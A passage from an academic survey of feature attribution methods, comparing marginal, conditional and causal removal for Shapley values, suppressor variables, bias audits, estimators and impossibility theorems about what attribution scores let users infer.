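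Pluralists reply that the model does use $X_2$. Changing that input alone changes the output. If a developer drops it and retrains, even the best possible model will be right only 75% of the time. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which reports early experiments on this problem, itself notes that a suppressor depends on the outcome given the other feature. A score of 0 for $X_2$ would mislead a developer deciding which columns to keep.

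Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to use a feature in such a case. The output equals Z, which is independent of N, so the output does not vary with $X_2$ across the data. If N changed, both features would change but the output would stay the same. The model still needs $X_2$ to keep the noise out of its output.

The distinction matters to the regulator. Suppose $X_2$ records an applicant's sex, and $X_1$ is the result of a test that measures ability but favours one sex. A large score for sex would look like evidence of discrimination, even though the model is correcting for a biased test. The score correctly describes the function the model computes, as the pluralist says, but the regulator needs to know why the model responds to sex, and that depends on how the data came about.

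Suppressors can also produce scores with a misleading sign. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. If a patient with high glucose has eaten a lot of carbohydrates, the breakfast accounts for some of the reading, so diabetes is less likely. Conditional Shapley values therefore give negative scores to large breakfasts, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. In a second simulation, a high body mass index gets negative scores even though, by itself, it indicates a higher risk. The statistical association property does not rule out this second result, because body mass index is associated with diabetes.

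Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that treats the other features as if someone had set them from outside. A glucose reading set in this way gives no evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast scores 0. But to compute these scores, the user must know which variables cause which, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that finding this out often takes expert knowledge.

They also explain why scoring each feature by its own association with the outcome isn't enough. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe's version uses 0 and 1, but then each feature carries some information alone.) A method with the statistical association property would have to score both features at 0. This is awkward for Haufe and colleagues,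 who include discovering unknown interactions between genes among the purposes that require the property. Effects rarely cancel so exactly in real data, but the example shows that the property, like relevance in the work of Marques-Silva and colleagues, suits some purposes better than others.

It is also unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* found that SHAP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, but cautioned that the extent of the problem is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

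### A test with watermarks

People often use attribution scores to check whether a model relies on a misleading clue, such as a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one kind. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are suited to this. They trained neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of a collection of 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so it did not help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

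The networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. On a standard measure of performance, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, they scored 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its scores from gradients. They divided the average absolute importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. If the scores reflected what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been much higher for networks that relied on the clue. Instead, for all three groups of networks, it was about 2 on images with a watermark and about 1 on the same images without it. The presence of a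 watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermarks had been informative explained only 2% or 3%. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, or how much a part of an image stands out. A second experiment, which changed the brightness of whole images, supported this conclusion for four of the five methods.

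A pluralist can answer part of this. A network may respond to watermark pixels even if it never saw a watermark in training, and a high score would then describe its behaviour correctly. The score also depends on the baseline. Clark and colleagues used a baseline of zeros for Gradient SHAP, so the method compared each picture with a black one, and a bright watermark differs a great deal from black. When they repeated the experiment with the colour coding reversed, so that zero meant white, the networks performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. A pluralist should expect this, because reversing the coding changes the baseline and therefore the question the method answers.

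The reply explains the scores but doesn't make them useful for their original purpose. Someone who kept the default settings, as Clark and colleagues did, and wanted to know whether the network relied on a misleading clue would have got an answer that depended heavily on brightness. But the study tested only one type of network, and none of its five methods used conditional removal, so it does not show that every removal-based method would fail in this way.

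### Decisions that remain with the user

Even after a user knows the purpose of an explanation and has chosen between marginal and conditional removal, several other decisions can change the scores.

One is the reference population. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference distribution that someone has chosen. In the loan example, changing the comparison group reduced income's score from 2/3 to 0, so a bank that wanted to play down income's role would have a reason to compare the applicant with people who also have sufficient income.

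The explanation also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a model predicts the probability of repayment, and having a guarantor multiplies the odds of repayment by 9. A guarantor then raises one applicant's predicted chance of repaying from 50% to 90%, and another's from 90% to almost 99%. If we compare each applicant with an otherwise identical person who has no guarantor, the guarantor's Shapley value is the difference between the two outputs. Measured in probability, this is 40 percentage points for the first applicant and 9 for the second. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, it is the same for both. In the framework, the probability and log-odds versions both count as explanations of "one prediction".

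The user also decides how to weight the coalitions, whether by choosing between Shapley and Banzhaf values or by leaving some coalitions out altogether. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) leaves some out by using asymmetric Shapley values, Frye and colleagues' version in which causes arrive before their effects. Suppose the bank decides that income comes before both collateral and guarantor, because people with money find it easier to obtain either. In the original loan example, income then always arrives first and never brings approval by itself, so its score falls from 2/3 to 0, while collateral and guarantor get 1/2 each. The bank would get the same scores by comparing the applicant with people who have sufficient income, so a reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell which decision had produced them.

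Finally, someone has to decide what counts as one feature. Merging collateral and guarantor into a single feature, "security", lowers income's Shapley value from 2/3 to 1/2, as the earlier comparison with Banzhaf values showed. The bank can also raise income's value by splitting security into more features. Suppose the form lists nine kinds of security, any one of which is enough, and an applicant offers them all. Income now brings approval in every order of arrival except those in which it comes first, so it scores 9/10, and the nine kinds of security share the remaining 1/10. Changing the form's layout has reduced the credit for security as a whole from 1/2 to 1/10, although the same applicants get loans. Removing one feature at a time would give income a score of 1 in every version, but it would give security a score of 1 as a single feature and 0 for each of its parts.

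The best pluralist answer is that any sound method needs decisions like these, including the methods the critics prefer. Whether a feature is associated with an outcome depends on the population, since age may be unrelated to a disease among adults but strongly related to it once the data include children. It also depends on what counts as one feature. In the example where the outcome is the product of two features, neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, but a single feature that recorded both would determine it. Martin and Haufe's method requires another decision, because someone has to supply the causal relations.

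If a method seems to need no such decisions, they are usually built into its default settings. The framework makes most of them visible, because the reference population is part of the removal rule, the output scale is part of the model behaviour, and the weights are part of the summary rule. It takes the list of features as given, but anyone who applies it has to write that list down. An applicant who doubts that income deserves 9/10 of the credit can then point to the nine boxes on the form, which would be much harder if the bank had said only that income was the most important factor.

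## What Should Count as Removing a Feature

Anyone who computes a removal-based attribution must decide what to give the model in place of an absent feature. Pluralists say that the user's question determines this choice. Much of the literature has instead been a debate over whether conditional or marginal removal is the right rule.

A model with two inputs shows how they differ. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The inputs usually match, and $x_1$ is 1 in 90% of the cases where $x_2$ is 1. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The table gives explanations of the model's prediction when both inputs are 1.

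| | Baseline removal (zeros) | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither feature present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with only $x_1$ present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with only $x_2$ present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value with both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $x_1$** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Shapley value of $x_2$** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Marginal and conditional removal differ only when $x_2$ is present alone. Marginal removal draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, so the average output is 0.5. Conditional removal draws $x_1$ given $x_2$, which makes $x_1$ probably 1 as well, so the average output is 0.9. Under conditional removal, $x_2$ contributes 0.4 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. These average to 0.2, so $x_2$ gets credit even though the model doesn't use it.

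The unused feature gets more credit as the correlation gets stronger. If $x_1$ is 1 in a share p of the cases where $x_2$ is 1, then $x_2$ scores (p − 0.5)/2. This is 0 when the inputs are independent, 0.05 when p is 60%, and 0.25 when the inputs always agree. An unused feature can also get a negative score. For an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, conditional removal gives $x_1$ a score of 0.7 and $x_2$ a score of −0.2, because someone who knew only that $x_2$ was 0 would expect the output to be 0.

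### A prediction from partial knowledge

The case for conditional removal starts from the fact that a classifier's output is usually an estimate of a label's probability given all the features. Covert and colleagues propose reading the prediction for a coalition in the same way, as an estimate of the label's probability given only the features in the coalition.

Estimates of this kind have to fit together. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% when the wind is westerly and at 20% when it isn't, and the wind is westerly half of the time. For someone who doesn't know the wind direction, the forecast has to be 50%. Covert and colleagues call a removal rule consistent with a distribution of inputs if its predictions for all coalitions obey the laws of probability together with that distribution. They prove that for any given distribution q, only one extension of the model to partial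 inputs is consistent. The core of the proof is one line:

$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y, x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$$

The absent features must have some values, so the first step sums the probability of the label over all the values they could have. The second step splits each term into the probability of the label given the full input and the probability of the absent values given the present ones. The model f already supplies the first of these probabilities, so the last step substitutes f for it, which leaves the conditional average. The proof then shows that removing features in two stages gives the same result as removing them all at once. A parallel argument covers models that predict a number instead of a probability.

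In the two-feature example, this forces the value for $x_2$ alone to be 0.9, because the model outputs 1 for 90% of the inputs with $x_2 = 1$ and 0 for the rest.

Marginal removal can produce predictions that contradict each other. Suppose another model outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the inputs are both 1 half of the time and both 0 otherwise. With only $x_1$ present, marginal removal gives 0.5 if $x_1$ is 1 and 0 if $x_1$ is 0, so someone who didn't know $x_1$ should expect the average, 0.25. But with both inputs absent, marginal removal averages over real pairs and gives 0.5. No distribution of inputs makes all these predictions compatible.

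The laws of probability alone are not enough to single out conditional removal, so the theorem is less decisive than it may sound. Covert and colleagues note that baseline removal is also consistent with those laws, under an imaginary distribution in which the features always take their default values. Drawing each absent feature separately is consistent under a distribution in which all the features are independent. Conditional removal follows only if we also require the distribution to be the real one.

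The theorem also depends on interpreting a partial prediction as an estimate of the label from partial knowledge. A developer who wants to know what a program does when one of its inputs changes isn't estimating the label, so they have no reason to require consistency in this sense.

### Changing the inputs of a program

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, side with the developer and argue that marginal removal is the right rule. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's real income and savings may affect each other or have a common cause, but the numbers entered for them affect only the program's output.

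Their argument uses a distinction that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made central to the study of causes, between observing a value and setting it. If a barometer falls, rain is more likely, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a value. If we set the inputs in S and leave the others alone, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

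Here Y is the program's output, and the right-hand side is marginal removal. Marginal removal requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs cause the output. In the two-feature example, setting $x_2$ to 1 has no effect on $x_1$, so the average output stays at 0.5 and $x_2$ scores 0.

Janzing and colleagues use the version of the example in which the inputs always agree, where conditional removal gives the unused feature $x_2$ a score of 0.25. They explain that this doesn't violate the dummy property, because the property concerns the value function, not the model, and $x_2$ changes the value when it joins the empty coalition. Users therefore can't rely on the property to give unused inputs a score of 0.

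Lundberg and Lee had offered marginal removal only as an approximation, so other researchers looked for better ones. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop this line of research, arguing that marginal removal was correct and that the definition it was meant to approximate was wrong.

Their numerical evidence adds little to the causal argument. They tested both rules on linear models, taking a feature's correct score to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. They simulated normally distributed data with three and ten features, and fitted 1,000 small linear models to readings from smartphone sensors. The scores from conditional removal differed from the correct scores under this definition. But marginal removal computes exactly those scores in a linear model, so the test measures how far the two rules differ and cannot show which one is right.

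Under either rule, averaging over a population can give two inputs different scores even when the model treats them alike. Sundararajan and Najmi criticize this using a model that adds two independent inputs, each either 1 or 2. Suppose the first input is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. When both are 2, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.9. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is sensible, because a value far from its average does more to move the output away from the average output. Baseline removal with defaults of 1 gives both inputs a score of 1. The two methods again answer different questions, since averaging compares the input with a population and baseline removal compares it with a single case.

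### Models that differ only on impossible inputs

The drawback of marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of values that seldom or never occur. In the two-feature example, when only $x_2$ is present, half of the draws pair $x_2 = 1$ with $x_1 = 0$, a combination that makes up 5% of the data. If a loan form asks for monthly and annual income, replacing only one of them usually produces a contradictory form. The training data contained no such forms, and nobody has checked the model's output for them.

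Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The models in the table below all output 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs on real data. The scores are for the input (1, 1), with the score for $x_1$ first.

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outputs $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
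| Outputs $x_1$, except for an output of 5 when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ | −0.75, 1.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The last model's strange marginal scores come from a single output that no real input triggers. A developer may want to know about that output, because someone could one day submit a contradictory form, but it doesn't help explain why the model treats real applicants as it does.

According to Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, every removal-based method gives equal scores to two models that agree on all possible inputs, but only conditional removal guarantees equal scores when the models agree on all realistic inputs.

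Lin and colleagues then ask how much the scores can change when the model or the input changes slightly. If the model changes, scores under baseline and marginal removal can change in proportion to the largest difference between the old and new outputs on any input, even an impossible one. Under conditional removal, only differences on realistic inputs count. They confirmed this advantage of conditional removal on synthetic data, using pairs of simple classifiers that differed little on realistic inputs.

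For a change in the input, the ranking reverses. Let L be the largest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes. Under baseline and marginal removal, the prediction for any coalition has the same limit L. Under conditional removal, the limit in their proof rises to

$$L + 2BM$$

where B is the largest prediction in absolute value and M measures how quickly the distribution of the absent features can shift as the present ones change. M is 0 if the features are independent. For two normally distributed features on a standard scale, their formula gives an M of about 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.54 at a correlation of 0.9. With L and B both equal to 1, the limit goes from 1 to about 2.2 and 4.1. A small change in one feature alters what conditional removal infers about the other, and the alteration can be large when the two are closely related.

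These figures limit how much the predictions for coalitions can change. To limit the change in the whole list of scores, Lin and colleagues multiply by a factor that depends on the number of features but is the same for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and single removals, so differences between these bounds come from the removal rule. They acknowledge that the bounds are worst-case and often far from what happens in practice. The bounds also assume exact calculation, which favors conditional removal because it is the hardest rule to compute.

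### Letting the question decide

Each rule therefore has a sound argument for it and a real drawback. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. Marginal removal is true to the model because it credits only inputs the model uses, while conditional removal is true to the data because it accounts for the correlations among the features. The paper compares the two on real datasets, including a health survey with records of who died.

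Statisticians had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Duey's *Shapley Explanations* traces the argument back to a 1980 method that divides the explained variance of a linear regression among the features by averaging over all their orders. Critics objected that the method could credit features the regression didn't use, and in 2005 Feldman proposed a replacement that gives those features 0. Grömping answered in 2007 that whether an unused feature should score 0 depends on the purpose. It should if the aim is to describe how the model makes its predictions, but not if the aim is to find out how changes in the world would affect them.

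Duey turns this into a procedure. The user first says whether the question is about the model or about the world. Questions about the world then divide into questions about associations, the effects of a change, and what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different.

| The question concerns | Kind of question | Average over values of the absent features that |
|---|---|---|
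| The model | Any | Occur in the population, whatever the present features are |
| The world | Association | Usually accompany the present features |
| The world | Effect of a change, or what would have happened | Would follow if someone brought about the present features |

The first two rows are marginal and conditional removal. The last row is a separate rule, which we can call causal removal:

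$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

Here X stands for a person's real features, and changing one of them can affect the others. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for the program's inputs, where changing one does not affect the others. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" for that reason, but Duey objects that the label fits only if the question is about the model.

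The difference shows in two questions an applicant might ask about a model that uses loan amount, income and savings. "What if I resubmit the form with a higher income?" is about the model, and only the income entry changes. "What if I earn more?" is about the applicant's life. If the applicant always saves a fixed part of their income, their savings would rise too, so both inputs to the model would change. Duey criticises Janzing and colleagues for assuming that every question is of the first kind.

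The procedure is better than choosing between two slogans, but for causal questions it leads to a rule that the user may be unable to apply. Let $x_1$ in the two-feature example stand for high savings and $x_2$ for high income, so the model uses only savings. If income causes savings and nothing else links them, giving someone a high income makes high savings 90% likely. Causal removal then gives savings a score of 0.3 and income a score of 0.2. If income and savings rise together only because both increase with age, giving someone a high income does not change their savings, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. The model, the data and the question are the same in both cases, so the user has to know which causal story is true, and they cannot learn this from data on income and savings alone. Duey accepts this requirement, and adds that answering questions about a particular person takes even more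 detailed causal knowledge than answering questions about the effect of a change.

Everyday questions can also be ambiguous. "Would a higher income have helped?" could refer to entering a higher income on the form or to the applicant actually earning more, so the person preparing the explanation has to ask which is meant. Anyone who settles on marginal removal still has to choose the population to average over.

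### The rule in a bias audit

Bias audits make a good test because both sides of the dispute have used them as evidence. *Shapley Explanations* describes an example from each side.

Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model chooses whom to hire using only gender. Lifting capacity is correlated with gender, so conditional removal also credits lifting capacity and makes the model look less biased than it is. Adler and colleagues consider a model that approves home loans using postcode but not race. Postcode can stand in for race, so an audit that reports no role for race would miss the indirect influence they are looking for.

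With the numbers from the two-feature example, the two audits produce identical scores under different labels:

| Audit | Feature the model uses | Unused feature | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving company | Gender | Lifting capacity | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Home loans | Postcode | Race | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |

An auditor who asks "Does the model use this attribute?" needs marginal removal, which credits gender in the first audit and gives race 0 in the second. An auditor who asks "Does the model benefit from information about this attribute?" needs conditional removal, which shows that the lender's predictions reflect race even though the model never receives it. Either rule misleads when applied to the other question. The 0.2 for lifting capacity would suggest that the company considers strength, and the 0 for race would suggest that race has nothing to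 do with who gets a loan.

The pluralists are right that the wording of these two questions determines which removal rule to use. But few people who commission an audit ask either one. They ask whether the model discriminates, and the answer may depend on both. Computing both kinds of score is therefore more informative than choosing one. If race scores 0 under marginal removal but clearly above 0 under conditional removal, that suggests another feature is acting as a proxy for race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both kinds of Shapley value in a fairness check called the Equal Treatment Inspector, using four prediction tasks from US census data.

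Even with both scores, an auditor cannot tell whether the lender has a good reason to use postcode. If flood damage makes people in some areas more likely to default, postcode would help predict repayment whatever the racial make-up of those areas. To judge this, the auditor needs facts about the housing market that no removal rule supplies.

A removal rule is also less suited to its question if the company has something to hide. Suppose a lender's records contain race and another column that always agrees with it, and the model uses race. The lender can switch to a model that uses the other column instead. Every real applicant is treated exactly as before, but the score for race under marginal removal drops from 0.5 to 0, which is literally correct because the new model does not use the column labelled "race". Under conditional removal, the score stays at 0.25.

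Lin and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues and others, who modified models so that LIME and SHAP no longer revealed the models' reliance on sensitive features. A modified model can behave one way on realistic inputs and another way on the artificial ones that these methods create. Frye and colleagues later showed that conditional removal can reveal this reliance. So an auditor who distrusts the company that built the model may need conditional removal even to answer "Does the model use this attribute?", a question whose wording suggests marginal removal.

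### Estimating the conditional average

A user who chooses conditional removal needs a way to estimate the conditional averages, because a dataset rarely has enough matching rows to compute them directly.

A method by Aas and colleagues weights each row of the data by how closely it matches the present features, then averages the model's output over the weighted rows. The user sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it hardly falls at all, every row counts equally and the result is marginal removal. If it falls very steeply, only the nearest row counts, which is close to requiring an exact match. Sundararajan and Najmi found that when an exact match is required, every feature can get the same score. The setting therefore determines where the method falls between these two rules, and users often leave it at its default.

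Other methods assume that the data follow a known shape, such as a normal distribution. Training a surrogate model avoids the need to estimate a distribution. During training, random sets of features are hidden, and the loss function penalises the difference between the surrogate's output and the original model's output for the full input. Covert and colleagues prove that, for common loss functions, the best surrogate gives exactly the conditional averages.

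The proof requires the choice of hidden features to be independent of the input. L2X, which picks a fixed number of features to reproduce the model's output, breaks this condition because it learns which features to show for each input. The choice itself can then carry information to the surrogate. A later method, REAL-X, was designed to correct this. Two auditors can therefore agree on the question and on conditional removal but still report different scores because they used different estimators.

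### What the choice changed on census data

A census-income experiment by Covert and colleagues gives some idea of how much these choices matter in practice. They applied 30 methods, each pairing one of six removal rules with one of five summary rules, to 256 people. Because the data had only twelve features, they could train a separate model for each of the 4,096 feature subsets.

To compare methods, they measured the average distance between the lists of scores for the same person, changing only the removal rule or only the summary rule. The removal rules fell into two groups:

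| Removal rule | What replaces an absent feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default values | The average, or the most common category | Far from the other rules |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely | Far from the other rules |
| Product of marginals | A value from the data, drawn separately for each feature | Close to the three rules below |
| Marginal | Values from the data, drawn jointly | Almost identical to the product of marginals |
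| Surrogate | Nothing, because a second model predicts without the feature | Closest to separate models |
| Separate models | Nothing, because each subset has its own model | Closest to the surrogate |

Shapley and Banzhaf values were close to each other on this dataset, so the choice between them made little difference. Replacing absent features with fixed defaults instead of values from the data would have changed the explanation a great deal, which suggests that defaults are not a neutral starting point.

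The results are less informative about the dispute between marginal and conditional removal. The last two rules in the table approximate conditional removal, and their scores were fairly similar to those from marginal removal. But marginal and conditional removal can only give different scores if the features are related and the model's output reflects that relationship, which may barely have been true in this dataset. The scores could differ much more when features are closely related, as in the two-feature example.

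Covert and colleagues also used the scores from the separate models as a benchmark, since these were their best guide to the true conditional averages. The surrogate came closest on average, and marginal removal was usually further away. But the surrogate also produced more outliers, so its scores for a few people were far from the benchmark. A user looking at one person's explanation can't tell whether it is one of those cases without also training the separate models, and thirty features would require more than a billion models.

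## What a Shapley Value Does and Does Not Let a User Infer

If a user chooses a suitable removal rule and computes the Shapley values exactly, the scores correctly give each feature's average contribution. Few users infer only that. Someone who sees a score of 0 is likely to conclude that the feature doesn't matter, and someone who sees a high score may conclude that more of the feature would help. Pluralists accept that these are different questions from the one about average contribution, so it matters whether a user can infer the answer to one from the answer to another.

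### Different models with the same scores

Suppose a model has a single feature that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the output for the person's own input minus the average output. The table shows three such models and the score each gives to someone whose input is 1.

| Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Average output | Shapley value at 1 | Effect of moving from 1 to 2 |
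|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Rises by 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Falls by 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | No change |

The score of 0 is correct in all three rows, because the model's output for this person equals the average. But someone who knows only the score can't tell whether to raise the feature, lower it or leave it alone.

The loan example is ambiguous for another reason. With zeros as the baseline, the loan rule has the same Shapley values as the points model from earlier, which computes (4 × income + collateral + guarantor)/6. The two models respond differently when the applicant loses something:

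| What the applicant loses | Loan rule | Points model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 0 | 1/3 |
| Collateral | 1 | 5/6 |
| Collateral and guarantor | 0 | 2/3 |

Income's score of 2/3 means that losing income would lower the output by 2/3 in the points model, but not in the loan rule.

In the one-feature model, the ambiguity comes from comparing the person with an average over the whole range of inputs, when the user wants to know about nearby inputs. In the loan example, it comes from averaging a feature's contributions over coalitions. Fixing one problem may not help with the other.

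### A theorem about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in the one-feature example affects any moderately flexible kind of model. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value and the others stay fixed. For example, an applicant may wonder whether a slightly higher income would help.

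The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls, and must choose between them by looking only at the attribution scores. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly accepting the second. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and picks the second hypothesis with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no way of reading the scores does better:

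$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output, which is the efficiency property with the average output as the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP with marginal removal and Integrated Gradients both have these properties.

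The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and the comparison data must include at least one training example with a value outside the short range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the person and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the effect of a change.

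The proof can use a model that depends on one feature. Completeness and linearity then leave only one possible score for that feature, which is the model's output at the current value minus its average output. Because the average covers the whole range of inputs, changing the model's outputs far from the person's input can produce any score without changing the model's behavior near that input. In the table below, five inputs are equally likely, the person's input is 2, and the user wants to know about inputs from 1 to 3.

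| Outputs at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Behaviour from 1 to 3 | Score at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Rises | 0 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 1 | Rises | 1 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Falls | 0 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2, 0 | Falls | 1 |

Two models can behave the same way on inputs close to the person's and still get different Shapley values, or behave in opposite ways there and get the same value.

Changing the summary rule does not solve this. A model that uses only one feature has no interactions, so under marginal removal the Banzhaf value and single removals give the same score as the Shapley value. Conditional removal is a partial exception. It is not linear when features are correlated, as the earlier example showed by giving 0.2 to a feature the model ignored, so the theorem does not cover that case. But with a single feature, conditional and marginal removal are the same, and the ambiguity remains. (*The Attribution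 Impossibility* (2026) claims a separate limit for correlated features, that no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.)

### Worst cases and typical cases

Because the theorem concerns worst cases, it leaves open whether the scores are a good guide for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this with a family of simple curves. One version is

$$f(x) = ax^2 - x$$

where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the person has x = 1. The slope at that point is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 1/2. Suppose the comparison data have an average of 0 and an average square of 3/4. The score is then a/4 − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. Someone who takes a positive score to mean that the output is rising is wrong for every a between 1/2 and 4, which is about 31% of these models.

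Bilodeau and colleagues put the share of wrong signs for such curves between 25% and 50%, so the sign is somewhat more reliable than chance. The share depends on the comparison data. If the data consist of a single value near the person's, such as 0.87, the score nearly measures the local slope, and the signs disagree for only about 1% of the models.

To see what happens in practice, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They used these recordings to determine whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output reacted unusually strongly to the feature. They then checked how well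 the attribution scores predicted these results.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, some methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did much better, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. A version of LIME that adds small random noise to the input instead of removing features also did well on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

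The results for tables are more informative than those for images, because the image questions were about single pixels and people usually read an attribution map by region. A method could fail the image test and still show roughly which regions affect a network's output. The experiments also did not include decision trees, which many people use SHAP to explain. The theorem does not cover trees either, since a tree's output changes in steps and cannot follow a sloping line exactly. The impossibility result is therefore proven for flexible models that meet its conditions, while the near-random performance was observed in these networks on these two tasks.

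### Asking the model directly

The applicant can find out how a slightly higher income would change the model's output by entering that income and running the model again, without an attribution score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this approach comes with a guarantee if the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate L.

Suppose the user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. They try n random values in that range and conclude that the model is sensitive if any of them changes the output. If the output never changes, this procedure never raises a false alarm. If the output does change by ε somewhere, it must also change over a stretch around that point, because it cannot jump. Random values will eventually hit that stretch, and the chance of detecting the change is

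$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model give a 92% chance. If ten features can change together, as with ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct testing is practical for a question about one entry on a form but infeasible for a question about every pixel in an image. The assumption about L does not help SHAP, because the theorem still holds for models that satisfy it.

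### Refutation or premise?

Pluralists hold that different methods answer different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove something stronger for one pair of questions: even a perfect answer to the Shapley question may not help a user at all with the question about small changes. They conclude that "defining the end-task accurately and concretely is crucial", which a pluralist could also have written. The theorem therefore fails as an argument against pluralism, since it assumes that the user has chosen the wrong method for the question.

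The result does weaken two claims that often accompany the defence. The first is that the Shapley value is a sensible default for a user with a general interest in a model. Such a user will probably apply the scores to whichever question comes up next, and many of those questions are about changes. The second is that completeness and linearity make a method trustworthy. In the proof, these two properties force the score to depend on the model's behaviour far from the person whose prediction is being explained.

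Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of inference in published medical research. In a study of clinical trials, Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. The theorem does not strictly apply, because each criterion is either in force or not, rather than continuous. But the conclusion still doesn't follow, because a Shapley value of zero can be the average of large positive and negative contributions, as in the counterexamples based on relevance.

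A pluralist can respond by naming a use in which the user needs the average itself. For example, an insurer may want to divide the difference between one customer's premium and the average premium among the customer's characteristics. That difference is a real total, and Shapley values divide it. The defence is stronger when it relies on a use like this than when it relies on a general claim that Shapley values give insight into the model.

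### Scores as an approximate model

An attribution can also serve as a rough copy of the model, and a user can check the copy's predictions. For the loan, KernelSHAP fits an additive model that is exactly the points model, while the additive model for single removals gives 1 for income and 0 for everything else.

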